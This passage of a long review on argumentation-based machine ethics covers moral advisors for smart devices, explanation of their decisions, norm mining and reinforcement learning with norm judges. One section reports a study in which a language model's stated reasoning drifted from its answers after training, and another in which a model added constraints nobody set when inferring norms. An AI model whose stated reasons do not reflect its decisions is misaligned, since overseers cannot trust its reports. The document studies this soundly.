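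Publishing only the norms of the law and the manufacturer would not be enough to keep the household's norms private, because explanations of decisions cite norms. If the police ask why the house didn't alert them, a full explanation would include the medical exception. The house could instead report only that a permission from the household defeated the law's argument. The police could then trace the decision to the household's norm but could not challenge its content.

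### From a recommendation back to its reasons

To explain a recommendation, the advisor finds an accepted argument that ends in it and lists the facts and norms behind that argument. It does the same for the alternative that lost:

| Option | Fact | Norm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with the law | The manufacturer made the speaker | The law's norm on manufactured devices | recommended |
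| Report the threat | The data indicate a threat | The household's norm on threats | recommended |
| Protect privacy | The speaker collects user data | The household's norm on privacy | not recommended |

Each option follows from a true fact and a stakeholder's norm, so these derivations cannot explain why the privacy argument was defeated. To explain that, the advisor has to go through the attacks, which Liao and colleagues suggest presenting as a dialogue. The household might object that its privacy argument counts against reporting, and the advisor would reply that the law's argument defeats it. If the household then objected that privacy counts just as much against complying with the law, the advisor would reply that this attack fails because the law ranks above the household when there is a threat. The manufacturer could object that the speaker should collect data without permission,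 and the advisor would answer with its other active ranking, leaving no further objections.

The same dialogue explains why the speaker did not protect privacy. Liao and colleagues want explanations to be contrastive in this way because Tim Miller's survey of social science research found that people who ask why something happened also want to know why something else didn't. If a dilemma remains, the advisor can present each surviving option with its own defence.

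The dialogue is a good explanation, but it doesn't justify the table of contraries it relies on. The household might reasonably ask why complying with the law rules out protecting privacy. The only answer is that the table lists them as contraries, and no stakeholder is responsible for the table.

The decision is traceable because every argument records whose norms it uses. But a stakeholder can contribute a norm without supporting the decision it is used to justify. The trace for reporting the threat leads to the household, even though the household would have put privacy first. The trace for complying with the GDPR leads partly to the manufacturer, even though the manufacturer's only obligation conflicts with compliance. An auditor who counted the names in the log would wrongly conclude that both stakeholders got the decision they wanted.

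A trace may even contain a premise that the advisor does not accept. In the earlier example of the blasphemous joke, the advisor recommends calling the police, and the only reason it could give is the blasphemy, although it does not accept that there was any.

### A learned principle, explained afterwards

The Jiminy advisor builds its arguments before it decides. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, instead add arguments to an existing robot that decides without them. The robot assists an elderly person and follows a principle that a program learned from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions.

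The robot represents its situation as ten yes-or-no facts. A decision tree uses these to score each possible action on seven duties, from −2 for a serious violation to 2 for strong satisfaction. The learned principle compares the actions in pairs. It has ten clauses, and each clause sets a minimum for the difference between the two actions' scores on every duty. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet all the minimums in at least one clause.

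In the paper's main example, it is time for the patient's medicine. The robot has reminded the patient, who has refused it, and the robot's battery is full. Reminding the patient again and trying to engage the patient satisfy no duty, so the robot constructs no arguments for them. That leaves four actions, which differ on four duties:

| Action | Stay ready | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
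|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to its waiting position | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Under clause 7, an action is preferable if it is at least 1 better at preventing harm and not too much worse on certain other duties. For example, it may be at most 2 worse at doing good. Warning the patient is 2 better than charging at preventing harm and equally bad at doing good, so it is preferable. The same clause makes warning preferable to returning to the waiting position. Under clause 5, warning is preferable to notifying because the two differ only in that warning respects autonomy more.

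The translation uses assumption-based argumentation. Each action has an assumption that its consequences are acceptable, and this assumption supports taking the action. Together with clause 7, the assumption about warning also supports the conclusion that the consequences of charging are not acceptable, which attacks the argument for charging. The situation yields ten arguments, and none of them attacks the argument for warning. The only extension contains that argument and three others, which rule out charging, notifying and returning.

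If a carer asks why the robot did not charge itself, the explanation is that preventing harm to degree 1 is preferable to staying ready to degree 1, even if this violates autonomy to degree 1. Doing good is not a factor because both actions violate it equally. The explanation omits that charging would also have scored −1 on preventing harm, although the clause uses the difference between the two actions' scores.

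Liao, Anderson and Anderson prove that the arguments support exactly the actions that the original procedure could choose. This is a valuable guarantee for an explanation added afterwards, but it doesn't cover the scores behind the choice, which come from the decision tree. The arguments therefore can't show a carer why charging a full battery helps the robot stay ready, or why returning to a waiting position does a patient good when warning does not. The carer also cannot find out which judgements led to clause 7, because the paper leaves the connection between the principle and its training cases to future work. The Jiminy advisor can at least identify the stakeholder who supplied a norm.

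### Deciding and explaining with the same arguments

In *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019) warn that explanations constructed in hindsight may be rationalisations that do not reflect a machine's true reasons. They want the machine to decide with the arguments it will later use to explain itself.

One example is a hospital robot that can either answer a patient's request or recharge. The robot can't be sure from a request how urgent it is, since patients might exaggerate to get faster service, so it has to rely on probabilities. It should answer urgent requests. If a request is not urgent and the battery would not last for the task and the trip back to the charger, it should recharge.

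For each possible case, the robot builds an argument for every principle that applies. Each argument's weight is the probability of the case multiplied by the importance of the principle. The robot then adds the weights in favour of each option to that option's expected usefulness for the robot's ordinary goals, and picks the option with the highest total.

Suppose the battery is low and there is a 10% chance that the patient needs resuscitation and a 90% chance that the patient wants water. If the principle about urgent requests has importance 20 and the other has importance 1, answering scores 0.1 × 20 = 2 and charging scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so, leaving usefulness aside, the robot answers. Anyone who knows the numbers can check the decision, which Baum and colleagues consider an important property of such explanations. But if the chance of an emergency is only 4%, the totals are 0.8 and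 0.96, and the robot leaves to recharge.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot guarantee that the robot will always try to save a life. They say the robot may not be "verifiably" ethical but its behaviour is always justifiable. The second claim seems too strong, because although the robot can always show that its choice had the highest total, this justifies the choice only if the weights are right. Someone had to decide that an emergency matters twenty times as much as an empty battery.

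Unlike the speaker's dialogue, this graph also has no objections and replies. Its arguments never attack each other and only add weight to an option, so the explanation for not recharging is that recharging had a lower total. Baum and colleagues leave open how to extract a useful explanation from the graph.

### Do people judge argument graphs as the formal rules do?

The speaker's dialogue assumes that an argument regains its full strength once another argument defeats its attacker. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) tested whether people agree in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*. In one of their examples, the first argument is that Mary has a large phone bill because she doesn't limit her phone use. The attacking argument is that she does limit it, because she has a speech disorder. The reply is that she is a singer and therefore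 has no speech disorder.

Twenty people in Dubai rated their confidence in such conclusions from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 5.9 for an argument on its own, 4.0 when they also saw an argument attacking it, and 5.2 when they also saw a reply to that attack. The reply restored about 63% of the lost confidence, whereas the argument counts as fully accepted under Dung's rules.

The replies may have been weak, since some singers do have speech disorders. In a separate check with 18 people, the replies lowered confidence in the attacking arguments only from 5.1 to 4.1. Rahwan and colleagues suggest another explanation, that hearing one objection prompts people to think of others.

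In a second experiment, some of the 47 participants saw an attacking argument answered by two contradictory replies, such as "Cody is a rabbit" and "Cody is a cat" in response to "Cody is a bird". The grounded extension is then empty, but every preferred extension contains the original argument. Confidence in that argument recovered about as much as it did with a single reply, which favours the preferred extensions that the Jiminy advisor uses. With only about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

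*Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2019) used harder graphs. Sixty-one undergraduates imagined looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lie. In each argument, an islander said where a treasure was, and in many arguments the islander also called another islander untrustworthy. Each student judged six of the 12 graphs, which had three to eight arguments each. The students saw a diagram as well as the text, and discussed each graph in small groups before giving their final answers of accept, reject or undecided.

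The researchers compared these answers with six formal rules, including one called CF2. CF2 divides a graph into groups of arguments that can all reach each other along chains of attacks. It starts with the groups that nothing outside attacks, chooses as many compatible arguments as it can from each, and removes whatever those arguments attack in later groups. These are the rates of agreement for three of the rules:

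| Rule | All 61 students | 49 mostly coherent students | 27 of those 49 who departed from the grounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 75.0% | 82.8% | 73.1% |
| Preferred | 68.4% | 75.2% | 73.7% |
| CF2 | 75.5% | 82.2% | 79.8% |

An answer is coherent if it fits the student's own answers about the argument's attackers. For example, it is coherent to reject an argument after accepting one of its attackers. The grounded rule did well partly because it counts 48 of the test's 60 arguments as undecided, so a student who ticked "undecided" every time would match it 80% of the time. Cramer and Guillaume think some students used this shortcut because the task was difficult. In their earlier study, which used simpler graphs about familiar topics, the preferred rule predicted people's answers better than the grounded rule.

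CF2 would help the advisor detect disputes in which obligations defeat each other in a cycle, which it misses with preferred extensions. If the law's obligation defeats the household's, the household's defeats the manufacturer's, and the manufacturer's defeats the law's, CF2 gives three extensions with one obligation each. But the advisor could not explain any of them with the usual dialogue. If it accepted the law's obligation, it would have no reply to the manufacturer's attack, because only the household's argument defeats the manufacturer's and that argument is not in the same extension. CF2 is the rule that best matches the more careful students, but it does not guarantee that an extension can answer every attack on it, and the explanation depends on that guarantee.

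Agreement also depends on what people already know. Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, presented formal arguments in plain English and found that people agreed with the formal theory in most cases, with significant exceptions that seemed to come from their unstated knowledge of the subject. This matters for moral advice because a family knows much about its own teenager that is not in the graph. Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Reasoning on conflicting information*, wrote that it was still unclear which formal rule best predicts human judgement.

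### Agreement, persuasion and understanding

These experiments measure whether people reach the same verdict as the formalism. An affected person can understand a decision without accepting it, or the reverse. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that software may do better to avoid raising an objection, even one it can answer, because people remain less confident afterwards. This advice can make an explanation more persuasive but less transparent. An advisor that followed it would leave out the privacy argument when explaining the report to the household.

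Liao, Anderson and Anderson chose to provide justifications partly because a study of expert systems had found that justifications changed users' attitudes more than other kinds of explanation. They also expect people to trust robots more if the robots argue for their actions. They report no test of this with patients or carers, and even if trust did increase, that would not show that anyone understood the robot.

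A better test would be to give people an explanation, change one fact and ask them to predict the new decision. Members of the household could read why the speaker reported the threat and then say what it would do if there were no threat. If they understood the ranking norms, they would expect it to protect their privacy. The same test could show whether they knew which norm to challenge.

Larger graphs are harder to understand. The speaker's example has 12 arguments, including the four brute facts and two rankings, which is more than any graph that Cramer and Guillaume's students saw. Even with diagrams and group discussions, 12 of the 61 students gave incoherent answers more than a fifth of the time. The hospital robot's graphs could be far larger, because 12 unknown yes-or-no facts give 4,096 possible cases, and the robot needs an argument for each principle that applies in each case.

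A machine can shorten the explanation, since people usually expect only one or two causes, but someone has to choose which ones to include. The speaker could tell the household that its own norm required the report, or that the law outranked the household. Both are true, but the household is more likely to challenge the decision if it hears about the ranking. A manufacturer that wanted fewer complaints could build the speaker to give only the first reason. To prevent this, a regulator could require explanations to include any ranking norm whose removal would change the recommendation.

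### Before and after the arguments

Even a complete explanation starts from the brute facts. In the speaker's case, the most important is that the data indicate a threat. The advisor relies on other software to turn sound into words and classify them as threatening. If that software mistakes a film for a conversation, the speaker will report an innocent family even though every step of the explanation is valid.

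Liao, Anderson and Anderson partly address this by applying argumentation to the robot's perceptions. In one example, its sensors report that the battery is both low and full. The low reading attacks the full one, but the full reading attacks the low one only if the battery is working normally, and the robot has information that it isn't. The robot therefore concludes that the battery is low, and it can explain why. This works because the two readings conflict, whereas a single false reading would have no attacker.

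Arguments may also leave the machine's behaviour unexplained. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* uses arguments, for transparency, to determine whether a norm applies, but the agent learns how to act by trial and error. The graph can show why a speed limit applied to a taxi, but not why the taxi took one permitted route rather than another.

### Moral arguments written by language models

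Language models can already explain moral decisions in ordinary prose, which is much easier to read than a graph. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tested whether training a model to argue well also makes it judge well. The study started with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 and 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic solver confirmed that each dilemma contained two duties that a person could fulfil separately but not together.

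For each dilemma, the model generated arguments from five ethical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It wrote eight answers to each of the resulting 780 prompts and compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders. Training then rewarded the answers it chose. Before training, the model also compared pairs from a separate set of human-rated arguments. It left a third of these pairs unresolved, mostly because its choice changed with the order. On the rest, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time.

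After training, the model used more words like "must" and "should", and its verdicts on ambiguous cases depended less on the order of the options. But its judgement did not improve:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
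| Model identifies the moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used synthetic dilemmas, and when they trained the model's private reasoning as well as its answers. They tested only one model size, with one training run per setup, and nobody rated the trained model's own arguments. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident and consistent argument as evidence of good judgement.

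It is also harder to tell whether such an argument explains the decision. In the main experiment, training rewarded only the visible answer, and the overlap in wording between the answer and the private reasoning fell by 35%. The researchers worry that the justification may stop reflecting how the verdict was reached, although less overlap does not prove that the stated reasons are false. In the Jiminy advisor, by contrast, the arguments in the explanation are the ones that produced the recommendation.

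Listing the norms in a different order never changes an argument graph's extensions. As with the language model, this consistency is not evidence that the premises are true. If someone describes a joke to the advisor as a threat, the advisor will accept that description every time. But its explanation lists the description as a separate premise, so the household can see which claim it has to deny.

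## Where do the norms come from, and can they be learnt?

The researchers who devised the smart speaker example also wrote its six norms. For a real speaker, someone would have to get norms from the lawmaker, the company and many households. In 2019, Liao and colleagues expected legal norms to be the easiest to get, because the law is already written in natural language. Manufacturers and users would each have to write a document stating the norms they want to be represented by, and Liao and colleagues called its form an open problem. They also assumed that stakeholders can name their values when the device is deployed and that these values will not change during its lifetime.

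By 2023 their proposals were more definite: the tables of situations and decisions, and a website that presents dilemmas and records the stakeholder's choices. They modelled the website on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not spare everyone.

### What a verdict leaves out

Tables and dilemmas record only a verdict on each case, and many different norms can give the same verdict. Suppose four facts describe a situation and the household ticks "no alert". The condition of its norm could be any subset of those facts, which gives 2⁴ = 16 candidates. Adding cases would narrow these down but make the table longer.

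The tick could also mean either that the speaker is obliged not to alert anyone or only that it is permitted not to. The Jiminy advisor ranks permissions above obligations, so a knowledge engineer who guesses wrong may give the household's view far too much force or too little. Or the household may think the overheard remark was a joke, in which case it disagrees with classifying the remark as a threat and might well want real threats reported.

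Dilemmas also restrict people to options that someone else chose. A person who thinks a car should never decide whom to spare based on who crossed legally still has to pick one of the two groups, and the record will look as if legality either mattered to them or didn't. An interviewer could ask why, but interviewing every household that buys a speaker would cost too much.

### Mining norms from behaviour and text

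In the thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz proposes building some avatars from data instead. Users may lack the time and expertise to write norms, but they tend to resemble one another, so a program could model them from recorded behaviour. The first step is to find the norms, and the second is to find their exceptions.

The first step is called *norm mining*, and the thesis reviews 35 methods from about 15 years of research. Many infer norms from observed behaviour. One treats an action as a potential norm if it recurs often enough, and another compares the odds that a particular norm exists with the odds that there is none. Observation is safe but bad at finding prohibitions, because there are no violations to see if everyone obeys. Methods that learn by trial and error do find prohibitions, but they break them several times first, so a speaker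 that learnt this way might call the police on several families before it stopped.

Other methods learn norms by questioning agents who already know them, or by searching databases, contracts and legal texts. None of the reviewed methods works from audio or video, which make up most of what a smart home or smart speaker records. The review also reports a proof that it is NP-complete to find even one conditional norm with a deadline that correctly sorts recorded behaviour.

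Alcaraz advises against methods that cannot distinguish personal norms from shared ones, since people have many personal norms. This is good advice for studying a society's customs, but a household's avatar ought to include that household's personal norms, such as a family's rule that nobody tells the grandparents about the smoking. An avatar built from what users have in common represents a typical household, which may differ from the family that bought the speaker.

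For text, the review reports that Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from the bug reports of open-source software projects, has a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74. If a project had 20 norms, the tool would find about 15 of them and report five or so others that are not norms. Such errors could be serious in the Jiminy advisor, where a single wrongly extracted permission defeats every obligation that conflicts with it.

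Language models are now the obvious candidates for this work. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were often inconsistent in basic steps, such as inferring that an obligatory action is permitted, and that negation was especially hard for them. Models have improved a great deal since then, but such mistakes would be serious with a statute, because its exceptions often depend on "not" and "may".

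*NormGym* (2026) tests newer models on norms that they must infer by interacting with others. Seven language-model agents faced 50 norms for 200 steps each, producing 70,000 statements of what they took the norm to be. Another model scored each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers recruited 31 people to check its scores against human judgement. In one example, Claude Opus 5 correctly identified a rule about queueing but added two unsupported constraints, about the exit route and areas to keep out of. The scale gives 6 out of 7 to a correct rule with an incorrect constraint added. That seems fair as a measure of understanding, but in an avatar the extra constraint would be an obligation that the stakeholder never had.

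Neither study measures how often a model makes mistakes when it turns a law or a family's written wishes into norms, and Liao and colleagues' 2019 proposal depends on that error rate. Liao and colleagues also pointed out that an avatar has to construct arguments during a dispute rather than only find those already in a document.

### Inducing the exceptions from choices

For the second step, Alcaraz offers an algorithm called ARIA, which builds an argument graph from recorded decisions. Each record lists the features of a situation and says whether the person, or machine, took a certain action. The algorithm works as follows:

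1. It turns each possible value of each feature into an argument. It adds a *target* argument, which stands for taking the action, and a default objection, which can attack only the target.
2. It starts from a graph that contains only the target.
3. It tries the graphs that differ from the current one by a single attack, provided that a new attack connects to the target.
4. It tests each graph on every record. It removes the arguments whose values do not hold in that situation, computes the grounded extension of the rest, and predicts the action if the target is in it.
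5. It gives the graph a score, which is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of attacks divided by the square of the number of arguments. It continues from the graph with the lowest score, until it finds one without errors or reaches a limit.

The second part of the score is always less than 1, so a graph with fewer errors always wins and simplicity only breaks ties.

Suppose the action is reporting a recording. If the graph contains only the target, it predicts that the speaker always reports. Adding the default objection changes the prediction to never reporting. If "threatening words" attacks the objection, the graph predicts a report whenever someone utters a threat. If "a film is playing" also attacks "threatening words", the graph has learnt an exception and predicts no report while a film is playing.

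One variant, n-ARIA, adds arguments for facts that are absent, so that it can express more conditions. (The thesis illustrates this with a condition that holds when exactly one of two facts does. The graph it prints gets one of the four cases wrong, but other graphs with such arguments do work.) Another variant lets arguments support each other as well as attack. Alcaraz compared all three with a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that gives no arguments. These are the percentages of correct predictions on the 30% of each dataset held back for testing, averaged over ten runs:

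| Dataset | SVM | ARIA | n-ARIA | With support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6 | 95.7 | – | 95.9 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 95.1 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 94.3 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | 57.8 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 70.7 |
| Thyroid diagnosis | 93.5 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 97.0 |
| Iris species | 96.0 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 93.5 |
| Wine types | 99.1 | 91.7 | 92.4 | 96.7 |

ARIA averages 91.5% across the six datasets and the SVM 89.5%, but ARIA leads only because of the heart disease dataset, where the SVM did so badly that its settings may have been poorly chosen. On the other five, the SVM averages 95.9% and ARIA 93.9%. A graph that people can read would be worth losing two points. However, none of the six datasets is about norms, and duties have exceptions in a sense that flower petals do not.

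The seventh dataset, which is closer to the purpose, consists of 200 decisions from the Moral Machine. Of its five features, three compare how many people, children and animals are harmed in the two outcomes, and two record whether each group was crossing legally. ARIA and the variant with support both predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly, or about one error in 60. The thesis gives no SVM result for comparison.

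Alcaraz then examined the explanations for two scenarios. In the first, the car can spare either two people crossing legally or five crossing illegally. Both graphs lead to sparing the two. ARIA's explanation is that they were crossing legally and that the outcomes do not differ in the number of children. The other graph's explanation is only that they were crossing legally, and nothing in that graph can override this reason.

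In the second scenario, the groups contain equal numbers of people but different numbers of children. Under both graphs, the car spares the group that was crossing legally, and legality is the only reason given. The thesis is inconsistent about which group has more children. According to the prose, it is the group that the car spares, but according to the table of facts, read by the thesis's own definitions, it is the group that dies. If the table is right, following the traffic rules kills two more children than the alternative would, and the explanation doesn't mention this.

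### Learning from a moral judge

ARIA needs many past decisions. One can also start a machine with few moral reasons, or none, and correct it when it goes wrong. Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, develop this idea with a logic from the philosopher John Horty, in which a reason is a rule of the form "if X, do Y" and some rules have priority over others. A *scenario* is a set of rules that an agent might act on. Relative to a scenario, a rule is *binding* under three conditions:

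- Its "if" part follows from the facts and the scenario's conclusions.
- Its "do" part is consistent with those facts and conclusions.
- No rule with higher priority applies and conflicts with it.

A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding relative to it.

In their example, an agent has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. If it walks into someone on the bridge, that person falls into the water, and people in the water drown unless the agent pulls them out. Suppose the agent has already learnt two rules but no priority between them:

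- R1: if someone is on the bridge, wait.
- R2: if someone is drowning, rescue them.

Now one person is drowning and another blocks the bridge. To reach the drowning person, the agent must step onto the bridge, which R1 forbids. The agent therefore adds to its facts that it cannot both wait and rescue. There are two proper scenarios, {R1} and {R2}, and the agent picks one at random. If it picks {R1}, it removes the step onto the bridge from its available actions and stands still.

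A *moral judge*, which may be a human or a program, now tells the agent that it should have rescued the person because the person was drowning. If the agent had no such rule, it would add one. It already has R2, so it only ranks R2 above the rules in the scenario it acted on, here just R1. The next time both facts hold, R2 defeats R1 and {R2} is the only proper scenario.

People correct each other in much the same way. In the speaker example, the household never ranked its norms on privacy and on threats, and this method would supply the ranking. If the speaker did not report a threat, someone in the family could tell it that it should have, because lives were in danger. The Jiminy advisor would need somewhere to store the resulting priority.

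A single correction has wide effects, though, because it applies wherever the same facts hold. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built the agent and tested what happens. The judge was a program that taught it, over 100 episodes, to put rescue first. For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent on a weighted sum of rewards for delivering, rescuing and not pushing. These are the results for 1,000 episodes each:

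| | Agent with learnt reasons | Agent with combined rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The second agent made more rescues because it had learnt where people would fall in and went there early. The first had often finished its delivery by then. The 44 people pushed correspond to the 44 conflicts between the two duties. The second agent learnt that it could wait one step for the bridge to clear and still reach the drowning person in time.

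Dargasz argues that the first agent still reasoned soundly, because the judge did not know how quickly people drown. This is a fair defence of the judge but a less convincing one of the agent, which kept pushing people off the bridge when it had time to wait. In a further test, every episode began with the conflict and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the person in. Raising the chance of drowning at each step from 10% to 30% cut the agent's rescues from 761 to 413, but it still pushed 450 people in, compared with 456 at the lower risk. The case for putting rescue first was now much weaker, but the agent's priorities stayed the same because nobody had corrected it again.

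The judge may also agree with the agent's reasons but object to how it acts on them. In Dargasz's tests, the judge expected the agent to rescue whoever fell in first, but the agent had learnt to go to the nearest person. The judge then repeated that the agent should have carried out a rescue, which it was already doing. Such a correction changes only the rules and their order, so it cannot help. Taken literally, the update would rank R2 above itself.

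This assumes that the judge is consistent. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent human feedback to future work, but Dargasz suggests that the judge could be a group of the system's stakeholders, who are unlikely to agree. Suppose one of them ranks R2 above R1 and another later ranks them the other way round. If the agent recorded both corrections, each rule would defeat the other, and the only proper scenario would be the empty one. The agent would then walk on with its package as if it had neither duty. It would be safer for each stakeholder to correct only its own avatar and to leave the disagreement to the argument graph.

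### Is an induced norm the person's own?

A norm that predicts what people do may not be one they accept, because a log of their behaviour can look the same whether they are following a rule or a habit. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the two by people's attitude to deviations. If a family goes to the cinema every Saturday out of habit, nobody does wrong by staying at home, whereas people treat breaking a rule as a reason for criticism.

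People also break rules they accept. A household may care about privacy and still click through every consent form because it wants the speaker to work. ARIA would score a graph on how well it predicted the clicks, so the highest-scoring graph would represent the household as willing to share its data. The household would probably reject that norm if shown it, and would be right to, even if the graph predicted the clicks accurately.

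Alcaraz acknowledges another problem with pooled data, which is that a dataset may contain groups with different views of the same norm. If some families want every threat reported and others want none reported, an algorithm that minimises errors may find an exception, such as the time of day, that happens to separate the two groups but that no family would recognise.

Even one person's choices may fit more than one norm. The two graphs for the Moral Machine were equally accurate, but in one of them legal crossing decides the answer, while in the other the number of children apparently could change it. The data could not show which view the people held, so someone would have to ask them about a case where the graphs disagree, such as one person crossing legally against several children crossing illegally. Dilemmas would suit this well, because the program could choose the few that distinguish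 the graphs, and the stakeholder would not have to fill in a long table.

Liao and colleagues make each stakeholder entirely responsible for the norms it supplies. That is reasonable if the stakeholder wrote them, but a household cannot be responsible for norms that a program attributed to it without its knowledge. The household should at least see these norms, with some decisions they would lead to, and be able to delete them. A lawyer or regulator should review norms extracted from a statute in the same way, since an error there would affect every device that used them.

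The manufacturer is the party most likely to run the algorithm, but it should not check the household's avatar, because it has an interest in the result and also chooses the features. An algorithm can learn only norms that can be expressed using the features in its data. If the manufacturer records whether a family shared its recordings but not whether there was an easy way to refuse, the algorithm cannot learn the norm "share them only if we had a real choice", however much data it has.

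## Can the norms be changed or reused once an agent depends on them?

A household can delete a mistaken norm from its avatar, but whether the speaker then acts differently depends on how it uses the norms. If the speaker consults the advisor before every decision, the deletion takes effect immediately. If it learnt its behaviour from the norms during training, the deletion may have no effect until someone retrains it.

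### What has to be shared

Reuse could mean moving the same norms to another device, adding a stakeholder to the same device, or applying the same reasoning program, or engine, to another field. In the Jiminy advisor, all stakeholders share a language, a table of contraries and a set of facts, and only their norms differ. Each kind of reuse therefore leaves different work to do:

| Reuse | What can stay | What someone has to supply or check |
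|---|---|---|
| Same norms, another device | norms, most of the vocabulary | how the new sensors establish the facts, which actions exclude each other, ranking norms |
| Another stakeholder, same device | vocabulary, contraries, sensors | the new norms, any new concepts they need, the newcomer's rank |
| Same engine, another field | the definitions of arguments, defeats and extensions | everything else |

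A norm such as "if there is a threat, report it" doesn't mention a speaker, so it seems easy to move to another device. But suppose someone copies the speaker's norms, contraries and rankings to a smart display. The display collects no user data itself and only shows alerts from other devices, and its manufacturer is not registered in Norway. An alert now indicates a threat to many lives.

Three arguments remain: comply with the law, report the threat, and collect data without permission. As on the speaker, the manufacturer's argument for collecting data defeats the law's argument. On the speaker, a ranking norm corrected this by putting the law above the manufacturer. That norm applies only if the device collects user data, which was always true of the speaker but is false of the display. The advisor therefore drops the obligation to comply with the law and tells the display, which records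 nothing, to start collecting data without permission. The meaning of the norms hasn't changed, but the ranking norm relied on a fact about the speaker that nobody had reason to notice.

A new stakeholder can also reopen a settled case, as the manufacturer's subsidiary did, because the existing ranking norms don't cover the newcomer. If a regular guest joined the speaker's council with only the household's privacy norm, the dilemma between privacy and reporting a threat would return. Adding a stakeholder therefore requires deciding where it ranks, even if it brings no new norms.

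The engine is the easiest part to reuse because it doesn't depend on what the propositions mean. Liao and colleagues suggest applying their model to international law, with countries as the stakeholders. Only the fourth level would have to change, since the countries have no single set of ranking norms.

### Governor or adviser

Liao and colleagues describe two ways to attach the advisor to an agent. As a *governor*, it restricts an agent that has no moral reasoning of its own. The agent's planner proposes actions, the advisor marks those that the stakeholders' arguments support, and the agent chooses among them. As an *adviser*, it works with an agent that already has a moral reasoner. The reasoner can either hand certain situations over to the advisor, which acts as a governor only in those situations, or join the council as one more stakeholder.

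A governor is easier to move to another agent. It needs only the facts and a list of options, both in the shared vocabulary, so a manufacturer could replace the planner without changing the norms. A reasoner that joins the council has to express its views as norms, and Liao and colleagues do not specify how. It would also need a rank. If it keeps learning, one stakeholder's norms will change without anyone amending them.

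Liao and colleagues also consider giving users an "off" switch that disengages the advisor and leaves the agent's options unconstrained. This is a crude way to revise the norms, because a household that disliked one of the manufacturer's norms would switch off the law's norms too.

Consulting the advisor at every decision makes the norms easy to amend, but *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* raises several objections. The device has to reserve computing power for the arguments, and anyone who gains access to the stored avatars can alter them. The advisor also approves actions beforehand and never learns from their consequences. A taxi could legally enter a street from which every exit breaks a rule. An advisor that judges one action at a time also cannot take into account that a small violation now sometimes prevents a worse one later.

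The objection about consequences seems the strongest. As for computing power, the thesis itself reports that a laptop computes the grounded extension of a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks in about 6 milliseconds. (This doesn't include building the arguments, and the Jiminy advisor uses preferred extensions, which can take much longer.)

### One judge for each value

The alternative is to use the arguments during training. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. If the reward depends on the norms, the agent can learn to follow them.

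The AJAR framework assigns one judge to each moral value. Each judge has a graph of arguments for and against the agent's latest action. For environmental sustainability, low gas emissions count in favour and high emissions count against. The argument that the agent doesn't often run the equipment is neutral, but it can defeat the one about high emissions. The judge keeps the arguments that apply and computes the grounded extension. Its score is the number of favourable arguments in the extension divided by the total number of favourable and unfavourable ones, or 0.5 if there are neither. The program then combines all the judges' scores with the reward for the agent's ordinary task. *AJAR* (2023) applied the framework to energy distribution in a smart grid.

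*Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a thesis chapter on this work, notes that designers can change the rules by adding, removing or replacing judges, and that the learning agents then have to adapt. *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2021) tested this with judges that use logical rules instead of argument graphs. In a smart-grid simulator, the agents learnt to comply with the judges' rules even when those rules changed. This is good evidence that a learning agent can follow amended norms, but the agent has to keep learning and is likely to break a new rule several times before it complies.

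Combining the scores causes another problem, because a good score on one value makes up for a poor score on another. In an example from the thesis chapter, one judge gives an action 1, another gives it 1/3, and the agent receives the average, 2/3. A large enough reward for the task could make up for poor scores on both values. People often accept such trade-offs between values, but a legal prohibition is supposed to hold no matter how much the agent would gain by breaking it.

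### Fewest violations first

Alcaraz designed π-NoCCHIO, the system at the centre of the Pinocchio thesis, to avoid such trade-offs. It combines AJAR's judges with the Jiminy advisor's avatars and an existing method for teaching norms to reinforcement learners. The avatars no longer argue about what the agent should do. They argue about whether each norm applies to what it has just done. After every action, the judge does the following for each norm:

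1. It turns the sensor readings into facts, and the facts into the arguments that each avatar considers relevant to the norm.
2. It puts these arguments into one graph, in which the norm itself is also an argument, and computes the grounded extension.
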